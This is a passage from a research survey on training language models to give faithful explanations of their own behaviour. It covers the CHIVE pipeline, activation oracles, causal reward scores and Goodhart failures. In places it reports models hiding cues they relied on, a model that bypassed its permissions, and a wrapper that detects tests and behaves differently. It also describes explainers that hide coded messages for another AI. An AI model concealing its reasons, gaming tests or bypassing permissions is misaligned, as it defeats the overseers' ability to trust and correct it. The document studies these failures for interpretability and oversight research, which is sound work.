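Another of their experiments fits poorly with a fixed threshold. They trained Qwen on labels made entirely from Llama's behaviour, while the regulariser kept Qwen's answers close to its original ones. The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of questions. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but the explanations still matched Qwen's behaviour better than they matched Llama's labels. Perhaps Llama's labels do less harm than random errors because they describe another model's consistent behaviour, and so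 still teach the general procedure. If so, labels made for one model could be reused for others.

The most direct evidence against the hypothesis comes from varying the learning rate. Higher rates made the model drift further from its original behaviour, so the labels became less accurate, which should have weakened coupling. Instead, the gap between how well the model explained itself and how well it explained the original grew, although both scores fell. There was no gap at the lowest rate.

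The gap may widen with drift partly because the old and current behaviour then differ on more questions, and only those questions can contribute to the gap. It could therefore widen even if the model favoured its current behaviour no more strongly on each of them. The result still counts against the hypothesis, which implies that enough drift should eliminate the preference.

Coupling also depended on the training method. With LoRA, which trains added weights instead of the whole network, coupling appeared only when the number of added weights was fairly large, though behaviour also drifted with fewer. Guo and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that coupling occurs "only when" labels stay sufficiently similar to current behaviour. In the full paper, they call their account incomplete, which fits the evidence better.

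The training also requires interventions that sometimes change the model's behaviour. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request regardless of who seems to be asking, almost all its labels will be "no change", and it will learn to repeat that answer. Guo and colleagues had hardly any examples in which removing the description of the user led the model to refuse, and their explainer never learned to predict that outcome.

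In all of these hint and patching experiments, the question specifies the intervention, either removing a particular hint or changing a particular activation. The explainer only has to say what would happen, which leaves little room for vague or evasive answers. But someone must already suspect a hint to ask about it. A model could answer every such question correctly and still be unable to say, when asked an open question, which part of its prompt affected its answer.

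## Training on causes found in ordinary conversations

To train a model to name the causes of its behaviour, researchers need examples where they know the cause but did not plant it. *Would this change your answer?* introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that finds such examples, mostly in real chatbot conversations.

CHIVE first runs a target model on thousands of prompts and samples 30 responses to each. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags odd behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and another model answers it for every response. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, reruns the target model on each version and records how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a separate judge scores how well these experiments support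 the investigator's explanation, and the pipeline drops weakly supported cases.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining animation code that contained a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The error rate was about 57% with the names "upper" and "lower", and about 20% with "range" and "offset". Adding a comment that explained what the parameters really did lowered the original error rate only to 73%.

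Causes like this can be hard to guess, even from the model's reasoning. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

The researchers use the measured results as ground truth rather than the investigator's explanations, some of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn these results into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims also sound reasonable, because the investigator thought each one was worth testing.

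### Tools that read activations

The researchers first used the claims to test sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders (trained to describe an activation so that a second network can rebuild it from the description) and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples of answering questions about system prompts, classifying texts, and predicting the words just before or after a set of activations.

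These oracles did well on models with implanted secrets. In one test, the target models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. But the oracle had not learned to express uncertainty, so it often guessed. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often give answers too vague to check, and confidently make things up when pushed to be specific. Some of their successes may come from "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the text near an activation and answers from that.

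*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reduced these problems with better training questions. The researchers split a model's reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first. The new oracles were less vague and made up fewer details, though they still made them up frequently.

In the CHIVE test, a predictor model read a transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of the tools. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for claims about Gemma. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

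| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped. This was also true with Qwen3-8B as the target, with more tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

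The tools changed the predictor's verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, mostly towards "this edit has no effect". With the natural language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

The researchers' main explanation is that the tools describe the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. They took 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour and had a language model check whether the autoencoder's descriptions gave the cause. The descriptions stated it explicitly for only three claims. Weaker clues were common, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by just 0.001.

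Some of the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had correctly leaned toward saying the change would matter.

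The same kinds of tools work on implanted secrets partly because an auditor can look for a concept that appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is usually already in the prompt, along with many things that had no effect, so an oracle that only reconstructs nearby text would give the predictor no new information. The researchers leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it.

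They also question how much natural language autoencoders contributed to earlier investigations, including the one that traced Russian replies to faulty training data. Given only a description of that behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 included the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. The people who wrote the description knew the answer, which may have made it easier to guess. Even so, the autoencoders may have confirmed a hypothesis that an investigator could have reached without them.

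### Learning to predict an edit's effect

The researchers also showed a model one of its own transcripts with a claim about it, and trained the model to answer yes or no to whether the claim was true. Half of the claims were true. Qwen3-8B learned from about 37,000 claims based on investigations by Opus. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned from about 40,000 claims based on investigations it had run on itself, so its gains can't come from imitating a stronger investigator.

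Both models improved on planted cues, although their training had not targeted them. One test used Reddit posts in which the user gave an opinion on whether the poster had behaved badly. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. With cues on exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still raised many false alarms. After training, the larger model raised almost no false alarms, but it still recognised only 11% of the influential opinions and 45% of the influential exam cues.

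Both models improved substantially on new CHIVE claims, including some from simulated safety tests. Their AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's, which had read the same transcripts but had no special training. On the larger set of claims before quality filtering, they outperformed Opus by 0.015 and 0.033. So from tens of thousands of experiments on itself, each model learned roughly what a capable outside model could infer by reading the transcripts.

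The researchers then ran the privileged-access test. After training on claims about Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Li and colleagues, however, had found an advantage for self-explanation with the same two models. That advantage may be fragile, or it may take more training to appear on the more varied CHIVE data. Both models might still have been learning the target's general habits, which they would need to know before they could use any inside information.

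A later experiment seems to show that a model has a large advantage in answering questions about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B, a separate role that uses the assistant's weights and answers questions about it. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907 on tests such as detecting lies, sycophancy and cheating on code. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data about Qwen, scored 0.684 and 0.647.

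But another outside model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.828 without this training. The two trained outside models scored lower, which suggests that the training transferred badly to them and that their lack of inside information doesn't fully explain their scores. The observer's lead over GLM-5.3 is probably a better measure of its advantage, though the two models also differ in other ways.

The CHIVE questions came in a second stage of training, and the observer had already reached about 0.90 without them. In that stage, it reasoned before estimating how often the assistant would show a behaviour after an edit. Its reward was

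1 − (p − y)²

where p is its estimate and y is the measured frequency. Together with multiple-choice questions about the assistant's behaviour, this training raised the observer's AUROC when it reasoned from 0.719 to 0.823, almost exactly GLM-5.3's score of 0.822.

### Learning to explain the behaviour

The CHIVE researchers trained other copies of the two Qwen models to answer an open question about the reasons for their own behaviour, so that nobody would have to suspect a cause before asking. The target answer was the investigator's report, rewritten in the first person. It included how often the behaviour occurred, the causes and the experiments that support them, the rejected hypotheses, and a summary. Training on one short paragraph instead of the report worked about as well.

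They tested these models on the same planted cues by asking why the model had given its answer. A judge model then checked whether the explanation named the cue as a cause, and the table shows how often it did. An accurate explainer would name the cue as a cause only when the cue had changed the answer.

| Explainer | Opinion changed the answer | Opinion made no difference | Exam cue changed the answer | Exam cue made no difference |
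|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Opus 4.8, explaining Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8, explaining Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

After training, Qwen3-8B's explanations cited the cue as a cause almost regardless of whether it had an effect. The rates in the table imply an overall accuracy of 52% before training and 51% after. A test that measured only how often the explanations acknowledged an opinion's influence would have shown an increase from 1% to 84%.

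Training raised the larger model's accuracy from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus. Opus did better on exam cues but gave the user's opinion as the cause every time.

Two versions of Qwen3-8B learned from the same investigations. The one trained on yes-or-no claims could usually tell an influential opinion from a harmless one, while the one trained on explanations could not. The larger model is a partial exception, since by the published rates its yes-or-no version was right about 64% of the time on planted cues, slightly less often than its explanations. That version almost never answered yes, so its accuracy understates how well it ranked the cases.

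The training examples may explain part of the gap. Every report explained a behaviour for which the investigator had found a convincing cause, usually in the prompt. Half of the yes-or-no claims were false, so a model could not do well by always accepting the suggested cause, and the reports also list rejected hypotheses. But the model rarely if ever saw a case where the right answer was that nothing in particular had caused the behaviour. It may have learned to look for a specific cause, and a professor's opinion attached to a short exam question is an obvious candidate.

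The reports also describe the results of real experiments, such as the error rates for different parameter names. A model trained to imitate the reports learns to describe such results without having run any experiments, in a format that makes its guesses look like findings.

In a simulatability test, five simulator models, from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits from the transcript, with and without the target model's explanation. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but misled the strongest with confident claims that were often wrong. The strongest simulators already predicted well from the transcript alone, so believing a wrong claim was more likely to spoil a correct prediction.

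Mayne and colleagues got better results from self-explanations, and the CHIVE researchers suggest that differences in the tasks explain this. An answer about a record with a few listed features has far fewer possible causes than a strange response in an open-ended conversation.

The researchers also think their tests may understate what the models learned. The training conversations were long and contained several plausible causes, unlike the short prompts with a single planted cue. In the simulator test, a correct explanation might not cover the edit being tested, and a weak simulator might draw the wrong conclusion from the explanation.

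The researchers first had a language model grade the explanations directly, but found this unreliable because explanations often came close to the right cause without matching it, and the untrained models could score well by offering many guesses. They then used only cases with a single clear trigger, such as one phrase in the prompt, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. All the trained models improved on this test. However, the same pipeline had produced both the training reports and the test answers, so the models may partly have learned which causes its investigators tend to identify. The researchers consider the result preliminary.

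### Causes that an edit cannot isolate

CHIVE covers only causes that editing the prompt can reveal, so anyone able to run the target model could check them this way. The researchers therefore describe their test as a proxy for harder cases, where nobody can run this check. If a tool can't explain a coding mistake caused by two parameter names, we have less reason to trust it on those harder cases, but the test doesn't measure its performance there.

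In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about CHIVE, one of the researchers gives the example of a model that avoids harming someone because it suspects it is being tested. One could test this by making the scenario more realistic and checking whether the model still behaves well, but it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model has the chance to kill a person. The researcher expects tools that read activations to be most useful in such cases, but says the CHIVE results were still a reason to trust those tools less.

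Anthropic uses these tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models. The blog version of *Would this change your answer?* discusses one finding from these reports, that a model bypassed its permissions because it viewed this as a legitimate strategy. The finding is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it not viewed the strategy as legitimate, which is a causal claim. The researchers recommend treating such claims as suggestive evidence until someone confirms them with an intervention. They also note that most of these case studies don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

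## Causal scores and human approval compared as training targets

Checking an explanation with interventions takes far more work than asking someone to rate it. Ferreira and colleagues came closest to testing whether the extra work is worthwhile. They trained a language model to score highly on an ordinary reward model, then repeated the training with the result of an intervention added to the reward model's input.

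They used two settings, each with a cue that the prompt told the model to ignore. In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra question, and the cue is the solution to that question, which the prompt includes among other worked problems. In BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun, and the cue is the stereotype about the profession named in the sentence.

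A reward model that reads only the prompt and the response can penalise a response that admits using the cue, but not one that hides it. In Math Book, one reward model gave correct responses lower scores if they admitted using the solutions. Without the instruction, correct responses scored highly either way.

Ferreira and colleagues first generated 16 responses to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. In BiasQA, this raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. The profession's effect on that share grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. The Math Book result is less clear. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, but the solutions' contribution to accuracy shrank slightly, so the higher accuracy isn't evidence of more cheating.

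They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two responses more likely and the worse one less likely. The reward model ranked ten responses to each question, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In the causal version, they also ran the question without the cue. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used the cue before scoring it. Under a stricter rule, they added the sentence only if the cue had produced the correct or stereotypical answer.

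The table shows the percentage of responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that were unfaithful. A response counts as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the cue was present, and didn't mention the cue. "Llama" and "Gemma" are the two reward models, named after the language models they were built from.

| Training | Math Book, Llama | Math Book, Gemma | BiasQA, Llama | BiasQA, Gemma |
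|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward model | 25.7 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Admission added if the answer changed | 24.5 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Admission added under the stricter rule | 22.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

Ordinary preference training clearly did harm in only one of these four comparisons. The added admissions helped a lot in BiasQA and little in Math Book. When the researchers added the admission to every response before choosing among 16, it had almost no effect, so the wording alone doesn't explain the benefit.

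The researchers added the admission even to responses that already contained one, so responses that disclosed the cue were penalised the same as those that hid it. The training removed the advantage of hiding the cue and discouraged using it, but it didn't reward honesty.

Some of the improvement also came from behaviour drift. With the Gemma reward model, adding an admission whenever the answer changed cut the profession's effect on stereotypical answers from 17.5 to 9.8 points, mostly because the model's default answers moved towards the stereotype. In sentences that used "person" or another neutral term instead of the profession, the share of stereotypical answers rose from 48.4% to 54.3%. In sentences that named the profession, it fell only slightly, from 65.9% to 64.1%.

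The method also requires knowing the cue in advance. When the researchers applied the Math Book models to software questions, the solutions affected accuracy less with added admissions in five of eight comparisons, but admission rates hardly differed.

### Evidence that preference training helps

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggested that training on human preferences might conflict with faithful explanation. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) expected the same, but found that Llama models gave more faithful explanations after instruction tuning, which often includes preference training. They tested the models on medical exam questions, using the score from *Walk the Talk?*, which correlates the real effects of the concepts in a question with the effects the model states.

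After tuning, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.217 for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 0.019 to 0.286 for the 8-billion-parameter model. These figures are based on only 20 questions. All four 90% confidence intervals include zero, and they overlap heavily. For the smaller model, the interval was −0.269 to 0.312 before tuning and −0.01 to 0.585 after. McMillan and colleagues warn that the untuned models wrote long, confusing explanations and changed their answers erratically when the question changed. Tuning may therefore have raised the score by making the models better at following instructions.

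*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023), a larger comparison of 11 open models, provides some support. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than their base versions, though Falcon models showed no clear pattern.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Ferreira and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model and chose settings where an honest response admits breaking an instruction. General tuning might make explanations more coherent and more relevant to the question, while further preference training teaches a model to hide whatever its raters dislike. Chua and Evans also found the preference for silence about a cue when no instruction forbade using it, so the problem probably extends beyond rule-breaking. But neither study used fresh human ratings, and nobody has trained the same model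 separately on human approval and on a causal score at scale.

### Why a causal score might favour true reasons

The argument for causal scores is that they come from the target model's behaviour instead of a reader's opinion. An invented reason fails when someone intervenes on the model to test it, so training on these scores should favour true reasons.

The claim about where the score comes from is only partly right. Some component, whether a predictor, a simulator or a word search, always has to turn the behaviour into a number, and the explainer can exploit that component too. Even Ferreira and colleagues' results depend on a language model that classified whether responses admitted using the cue. Its labels matched the researchers' on 95% of a hand-labelled sample in Math Book but only 79% in BiasQA, where it often marked responses as admissions when they weren't. Still, the score contains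 information about other runs of the target model, which a rater who sees only one response doesn't have.

Invented reasons fail a causal test when it targets the right thing. A model that claims to have done the algebra is easy to catch if its answer changes when the solution is removed. But invented reasons can pass when two features vary together, as income and postcode did in the lender example, or when the test ignores most of what the explanation says, as with the scripted confessions in Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST).

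Some interventions test whether a reason is persuasive. *FaithLM* (2026) gives a model a hint that contradicts its explanation and scores the explanation by whether the answer changes. It then revises the explanation and the prompt to raise the score. The paper argues from theory that the score is a sound measure of faithfulness. Suppose, though, that the archaeology model chose Hohokam because of the professor but cited maize and squash as its reason. A hint that the Hohokam grew neither could well change its answer, and the invented reason would pass the test. FaithLM's explanations also became more similar to human-written ones. That could mean the model reasons as people do, or that the score partly rewards plausibility.

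Whether training then favours true reasons depends on which other explanations also score highly. FastSHAP is the best case, because only exact Shapley values minimise its loss. L2X and INVASE are the worst, because a selection that carries a hidden code can score higher than an honest one. CST lies between them, because a partly invented account can get the same reward as a true one.

Training on human approval can be worse than training on a score that rates honest and misleading explanations equally. GPT-4o strongly preferred the misleading archaeology answer to the honest one, so training on its ratings would push a model away from the truth. With a tied score, the outcome depends on which explanation is easier for the model to learn. Well-designed causal scores have the advantage of not favoring the misleading explanation, but using interventions doesn't guarantee that a score will have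 this advantage.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a general version of the problem with human approval. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. They train a "reporter", a network that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

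People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and in those situations two very different reporters give the same answers. One translates the information the system holds, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, but the training data contains no correctly labelled cases like this. Training therefore doesn't favour the honest reporter, and the other may be easier to learn.

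Interventions help because they supply answers that people would not have guessed. Few readers of Gemma's explanation of the animation code would suspect that the names of two parameters had caused its mistake, but renaming the parameters showed that they had. An explainer trained on such results can't succeed just by predicting what people believe. But no practical experiment can answer some questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. For those questions, an explainer trained on other experiments still has to generalise honestly, which is the original problem.

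Christiano, Cotra and Xu also consider rewarding the reporter for being useful to another AI. An AI that can watch the same video gains little from being told what a person would believe after watching it, but could gain a great deal from the system's hidden knowledge. Their counterexample is a reporter that still tells people what they would believe, but hides useful information for the other AI in the details of its answers. They look for any plausible way a method could fail, so the counterexample is a warning about what training permits, not a prediction.

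Simulators and reconstructors are AIs of this kind. In the autoencoder that began with false descriptions, a second network was able to use text that was almost entirely untrue. Because CST keeps its simulator fixed, the simulator and the target model can't invent a code together, but the target model could still learn to exploit the simulator's existing tendencies.

*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) tests for hidden messages in a setting where the right answer is known. One network explains a certificate, a machine-checkable record that a system has some property, and another rebuilds the certificate from the explanation. The second network succeeded on 96.4% of reference explanations and 90.0% of the first network's, so most of its failures on the latter probably reflect bad explanations. A "private-language test" indicated that the second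 network relied on the visible content of the text, but the paper acknowledges that it can't fully rule out subtle adaptation between the two networks.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests of this kind don't measure faithfulness. The tests change a model's input or written reasoning and compare its outputs. They can show that the outputs are consistent with each other, which the paper calls self-consistency, but they don't examine the process that produced them. A model could generate answers and explanations through separate mechanisms that happen to agree. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

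Eight existing tests gave very different results on the same models and questions. On one dataset of sentence pairs, the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters passed between 1% and 65% of the time, depending on the test. GPT-2 almost never changed its answer when the text was changed, so it scored 100% for resisting a planted suggestion and 0% on three tests that a model passes only if damaging its reasoning changes its answer.

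This disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the tests are meant to measure different things. GPT-2's perfect score is a bigger problem, because if a model never responds to a cue, its score doesn't show how it would explain the cue's influence.

Mayne and colleagues offer one reply by defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They compare such an explanation to the simple models that LIME fits. On this definition, separate mechanisms don't matter as long as the predictions are right. But such mechanisms might agree on every tested input and differ on an important untested one, so the reply depends on how well the test inputs cover the cases people care about.

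Another reply is that an intervention shows more than agreement between outputs. If removing the professor's opinion changes the answer, and little else could have changed it, the opinion was a cause. An explanation that names the professor is then right about that cause, even if nobody knows how the opinion affected the answer. The objection still applies to explanations that are meant to describe the steps between the opinion and the answer.

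Researchers can also look inside the network or create cases where they know which explanations are faithful. Guo and colleagues' patching experiment suggested that a model's explanations reused much of the computation behind its answers. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zaman and Srivastava edited models to produce pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning. A good score should rank the faithful reasoning in each pair higher, but this tests the score only on the kinds of unfaithfulness that the editing creates.

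Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each word of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They consider it closer to the model's workings, but still a measure of self-consistency. But a word can contribute to an explanation that never mentions it. For example, the professor's name might strongly affect the archaeology model's argument about maize and squash, and this would raise the explanation's CC-SHAP score.

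### Training on one method's idea of importance

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, turned this kind of comparison into a training target. They had a model answer a question and write five explanations, then used LIME to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to each explanation. For DPO, they preferred the explanation whose word ranking best matched the answer's and rejected the one that matched worst. They repeated the process with Integrated Gradients.

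On common-sense questions, DPO raised the average rank correlation under LIME from 0.182 to 0.206 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training only on the best explanations, without the rejected ones, lowered it to 0.107. Three people rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a three-point scale, and the averages were almost the same with DPO (2.88) and without it (2.92), so the gain didn't come from more convincing text.

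Admoni and colleagues also had the trained model explain the original model's answers, which tests for behaviour drift. The larger model kept most of its gain, scoring 0.202. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 0.225 to 0.247 when it explained its own answers, but only to 0.227 when it explained the original's. Most of the smaller model's improvement therefore depended on changes in how it answered, even though its accuracy changed little.

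Models improved mainly on the method of measuring importance they were trained with, whether LIME or Integrated Gradients. The paper concludes that the methods capture different notions of importance. LIME and Integrated Gradients picked the same best explanation out of five only about 20% of the time, which is what random choice would give, although the paper describes their agreement about the best explanations as moderate. At least one of them must be a poor measure of which explanation is more faithful, unless there are unrelated kinds of faithfulness.

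The researchers argue that the models did not exploit quirks of the method, because a second measure of similarity also improved even though the models were not trained on it. That measure uses the same importance estimates, so any errors in them would affect it too.

Other projects also depend on proxy labels. Doi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no truly faithful explanations to train on, so they built approximate ones from word deletions. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) trains a system to explain which facial movements indicate an emotion, using a graph of how the two are related. When the researchers supplied a corrupted graph, training made the explanations faithful to that graph. With a verified graph, the explanations' precision in naming movements that were really present rose from 0.24 to 0.59. Adding a large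 set of noisy automatic labels then lowered it to 0.55.

### What happens to the other scores

If several scores measure the same underlying faithfulness, training on one should improve the rest. Sun and colleagues tested this with three small language models. They ranked sampled reasoning by one score, trained the models on the best and worst examples, and measured the effect on five other scores.

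Four of the scores came from damaging the written reasoning, such as by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. Training on one of these improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons. But some scores conflicted. In 8 of 12 cases, training a model to react to inserted mistakes worsened its score for giving the same answer after a harmless paraphrase. Training a model to depend on its reasoning may therefore also make it sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter.

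For another score, the researchers changed the network itself, making it unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step at a time, and checked whether its answer changed. Training on this score improved the damage-based scores and CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 comparisons, which makes it the more promising target. However, the average gains were small, and the method doesn't suit mathematics or code, where unlearning a number or an operator can disrupt unrelated calculations.

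Combining models trained on different scores produced much larger gains on the tests that reward sensitivity. On one dataset, merging two versions of Llama raised the early answering score from 0.121 to 0.376 but also made the answers less stable under paraphrasing. Sun and colleagues stress that no gold standard exists, so agreement between scores can't show whether the reasoning has become more faithful.

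### Where the ten approaches fail

The failures in the ten attempts fall into five groups. In the table, "seen" means researchers observed the problem in an experiment, sometimes through a deliberate attack. "Possible" means the method leaves room for the problem, and a dash means it leaves little or no room.

| Approach | Answer carried by the explanation's form | Target model changes to fit | Test inputs unlike real use | Dependence on one simulator | Flawed detector or labels |
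|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selectors | Seen | – | Possible | Seen | – |
| Masking scores | Seen | Seen | Seen | Seen | – |
| Attribution models | Seen | Possible | Seen | Possible | – |
| Neuron and activation descriptions | Possible | – | Seen | Possible | Seen |
| Predicting answers to edited questions | Seen | Seen | Possible | Seen | Seen |
| Rewarding a simulator's success | – | Seen | Seen | Possible | Seen |
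| Mentioning what changed the answer | – | Possible | Seen | – | Seen |
| Making answers depend on reasoning | Possible | Intended | Possible | – | Possible |
| Reporting the effects of interventions | – | Seen | Possible | – | Seen |
| Explaining ordinary conversations | – | Possible | Seen | Seen | Seen |

The "simulator" column includes predictors, evaluators and reconstructors that play a similar role. Encoding mostly affects methods in which a second network or a reader has to recover an answer from the explanation. Drift mostly affects models that explain themselves. Newer methods largely avoid the hidden codes of L2X and INVASE, but many of them lack the fixed target model that made the failures of those two selectors easy to study.

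### Safeguards and their costs

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons why optimising a measure can fail. In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score also selects for errors that happened to raise the score. In the extremal variant, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. In the causal variant, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In the adversarial variant, an agent with other aims exploits the measure.

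Flawed detectors and labels often cause the regressional kind. Suppose a faithfulness score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The expected quality of an explanation with score s is then

s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, only half of a high score is real on average. Scoring the chosen explanations again with fresh runs shows how much was luck, but takes more compute. Rescoring doesn't remove recurring errors, such as a word search that accepts "in a tutorially fashion" because it contains the inserted word. Such an error is closer to causal Goodhart, since adding the word raises the score without making the explanation more honest.

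People can help with recurring errors. They can tell whether a response mentions a profession, as Ferreira and colleagues did when they checked their judge model by hand, although they can't tell whether the profession influenced a pronoun. Ferreira and colleagues also kept the judge out of training so that the target model could not learn to exploit it. As a result, the reward could no longer distinguish a response that admitted using the cue from one that hid it.

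Causal Goodhart also occurs when the target model changes to fit its explanation, because agreement improves without the explanation describing the original behaviour any better. Freezing the target model prevents this, but it requires a separate explainer and may lose some privileged access. When one model must do both jobs, a penalty on changed answers can limit the drift, as it did for Guo and colleagues, but developers have to keep running the original model for comparison. Testing the trained explainer on the original model's answers, as Admoni and colleagues did, takes less work and shows how much of a gain depends on the change.

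Encoding can also be a case of causal Goodhart, as when a pixel's position raises the predictor's accuracy without showing a reader what the target model used. Training the evaluator on randomly masked inputs breaks simple codes, and sequential unmasking blocks even leaks that depend on hidden values. These methods tend to select more irrelevant features or need more computation. For text, researchers can paraphrase an explanation before giving it to the simulator, which removes codes based on wording but not those made of false statements.

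Unusual test inputs produce extremal Goodhart. For example, a score that worked on ordinary reviews may be uninformative on reviews with gaps in the text. Mayne and colleagues avoided artificial edits by pairing real records, but this requires data containing records that differ in only a few features. CHIVE, the pipeline for ordinary conversations, can edit almost any prompt, but it requires many more runs of the target model.

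An explainer that succeeds with only one simulator has probably reached a similar extreme, where its success depends more on that simulator's habits than on the content of its explanations. Testing it with an unfamiliar simulator, as Pres and colleagues did, takes fairly little effort. Testing with people is slower, and Hong and Roth's results suggest that much of the improvement could disappear in those tests.

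Adversarial Goodhart requires a person or system with an incentive to cheat. The clearest example is the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built, which detects a test and behaves differently during it. A capable model with an incentive to hide its reasons could in principle do the same without anyone building it in. The natural safeguard is to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, which is hardest for the high-stakes behaviour that people most want explained. Hsia and colleagues treat current scores as early attempts, and they point to differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data that emerged only after years of failed proposals.
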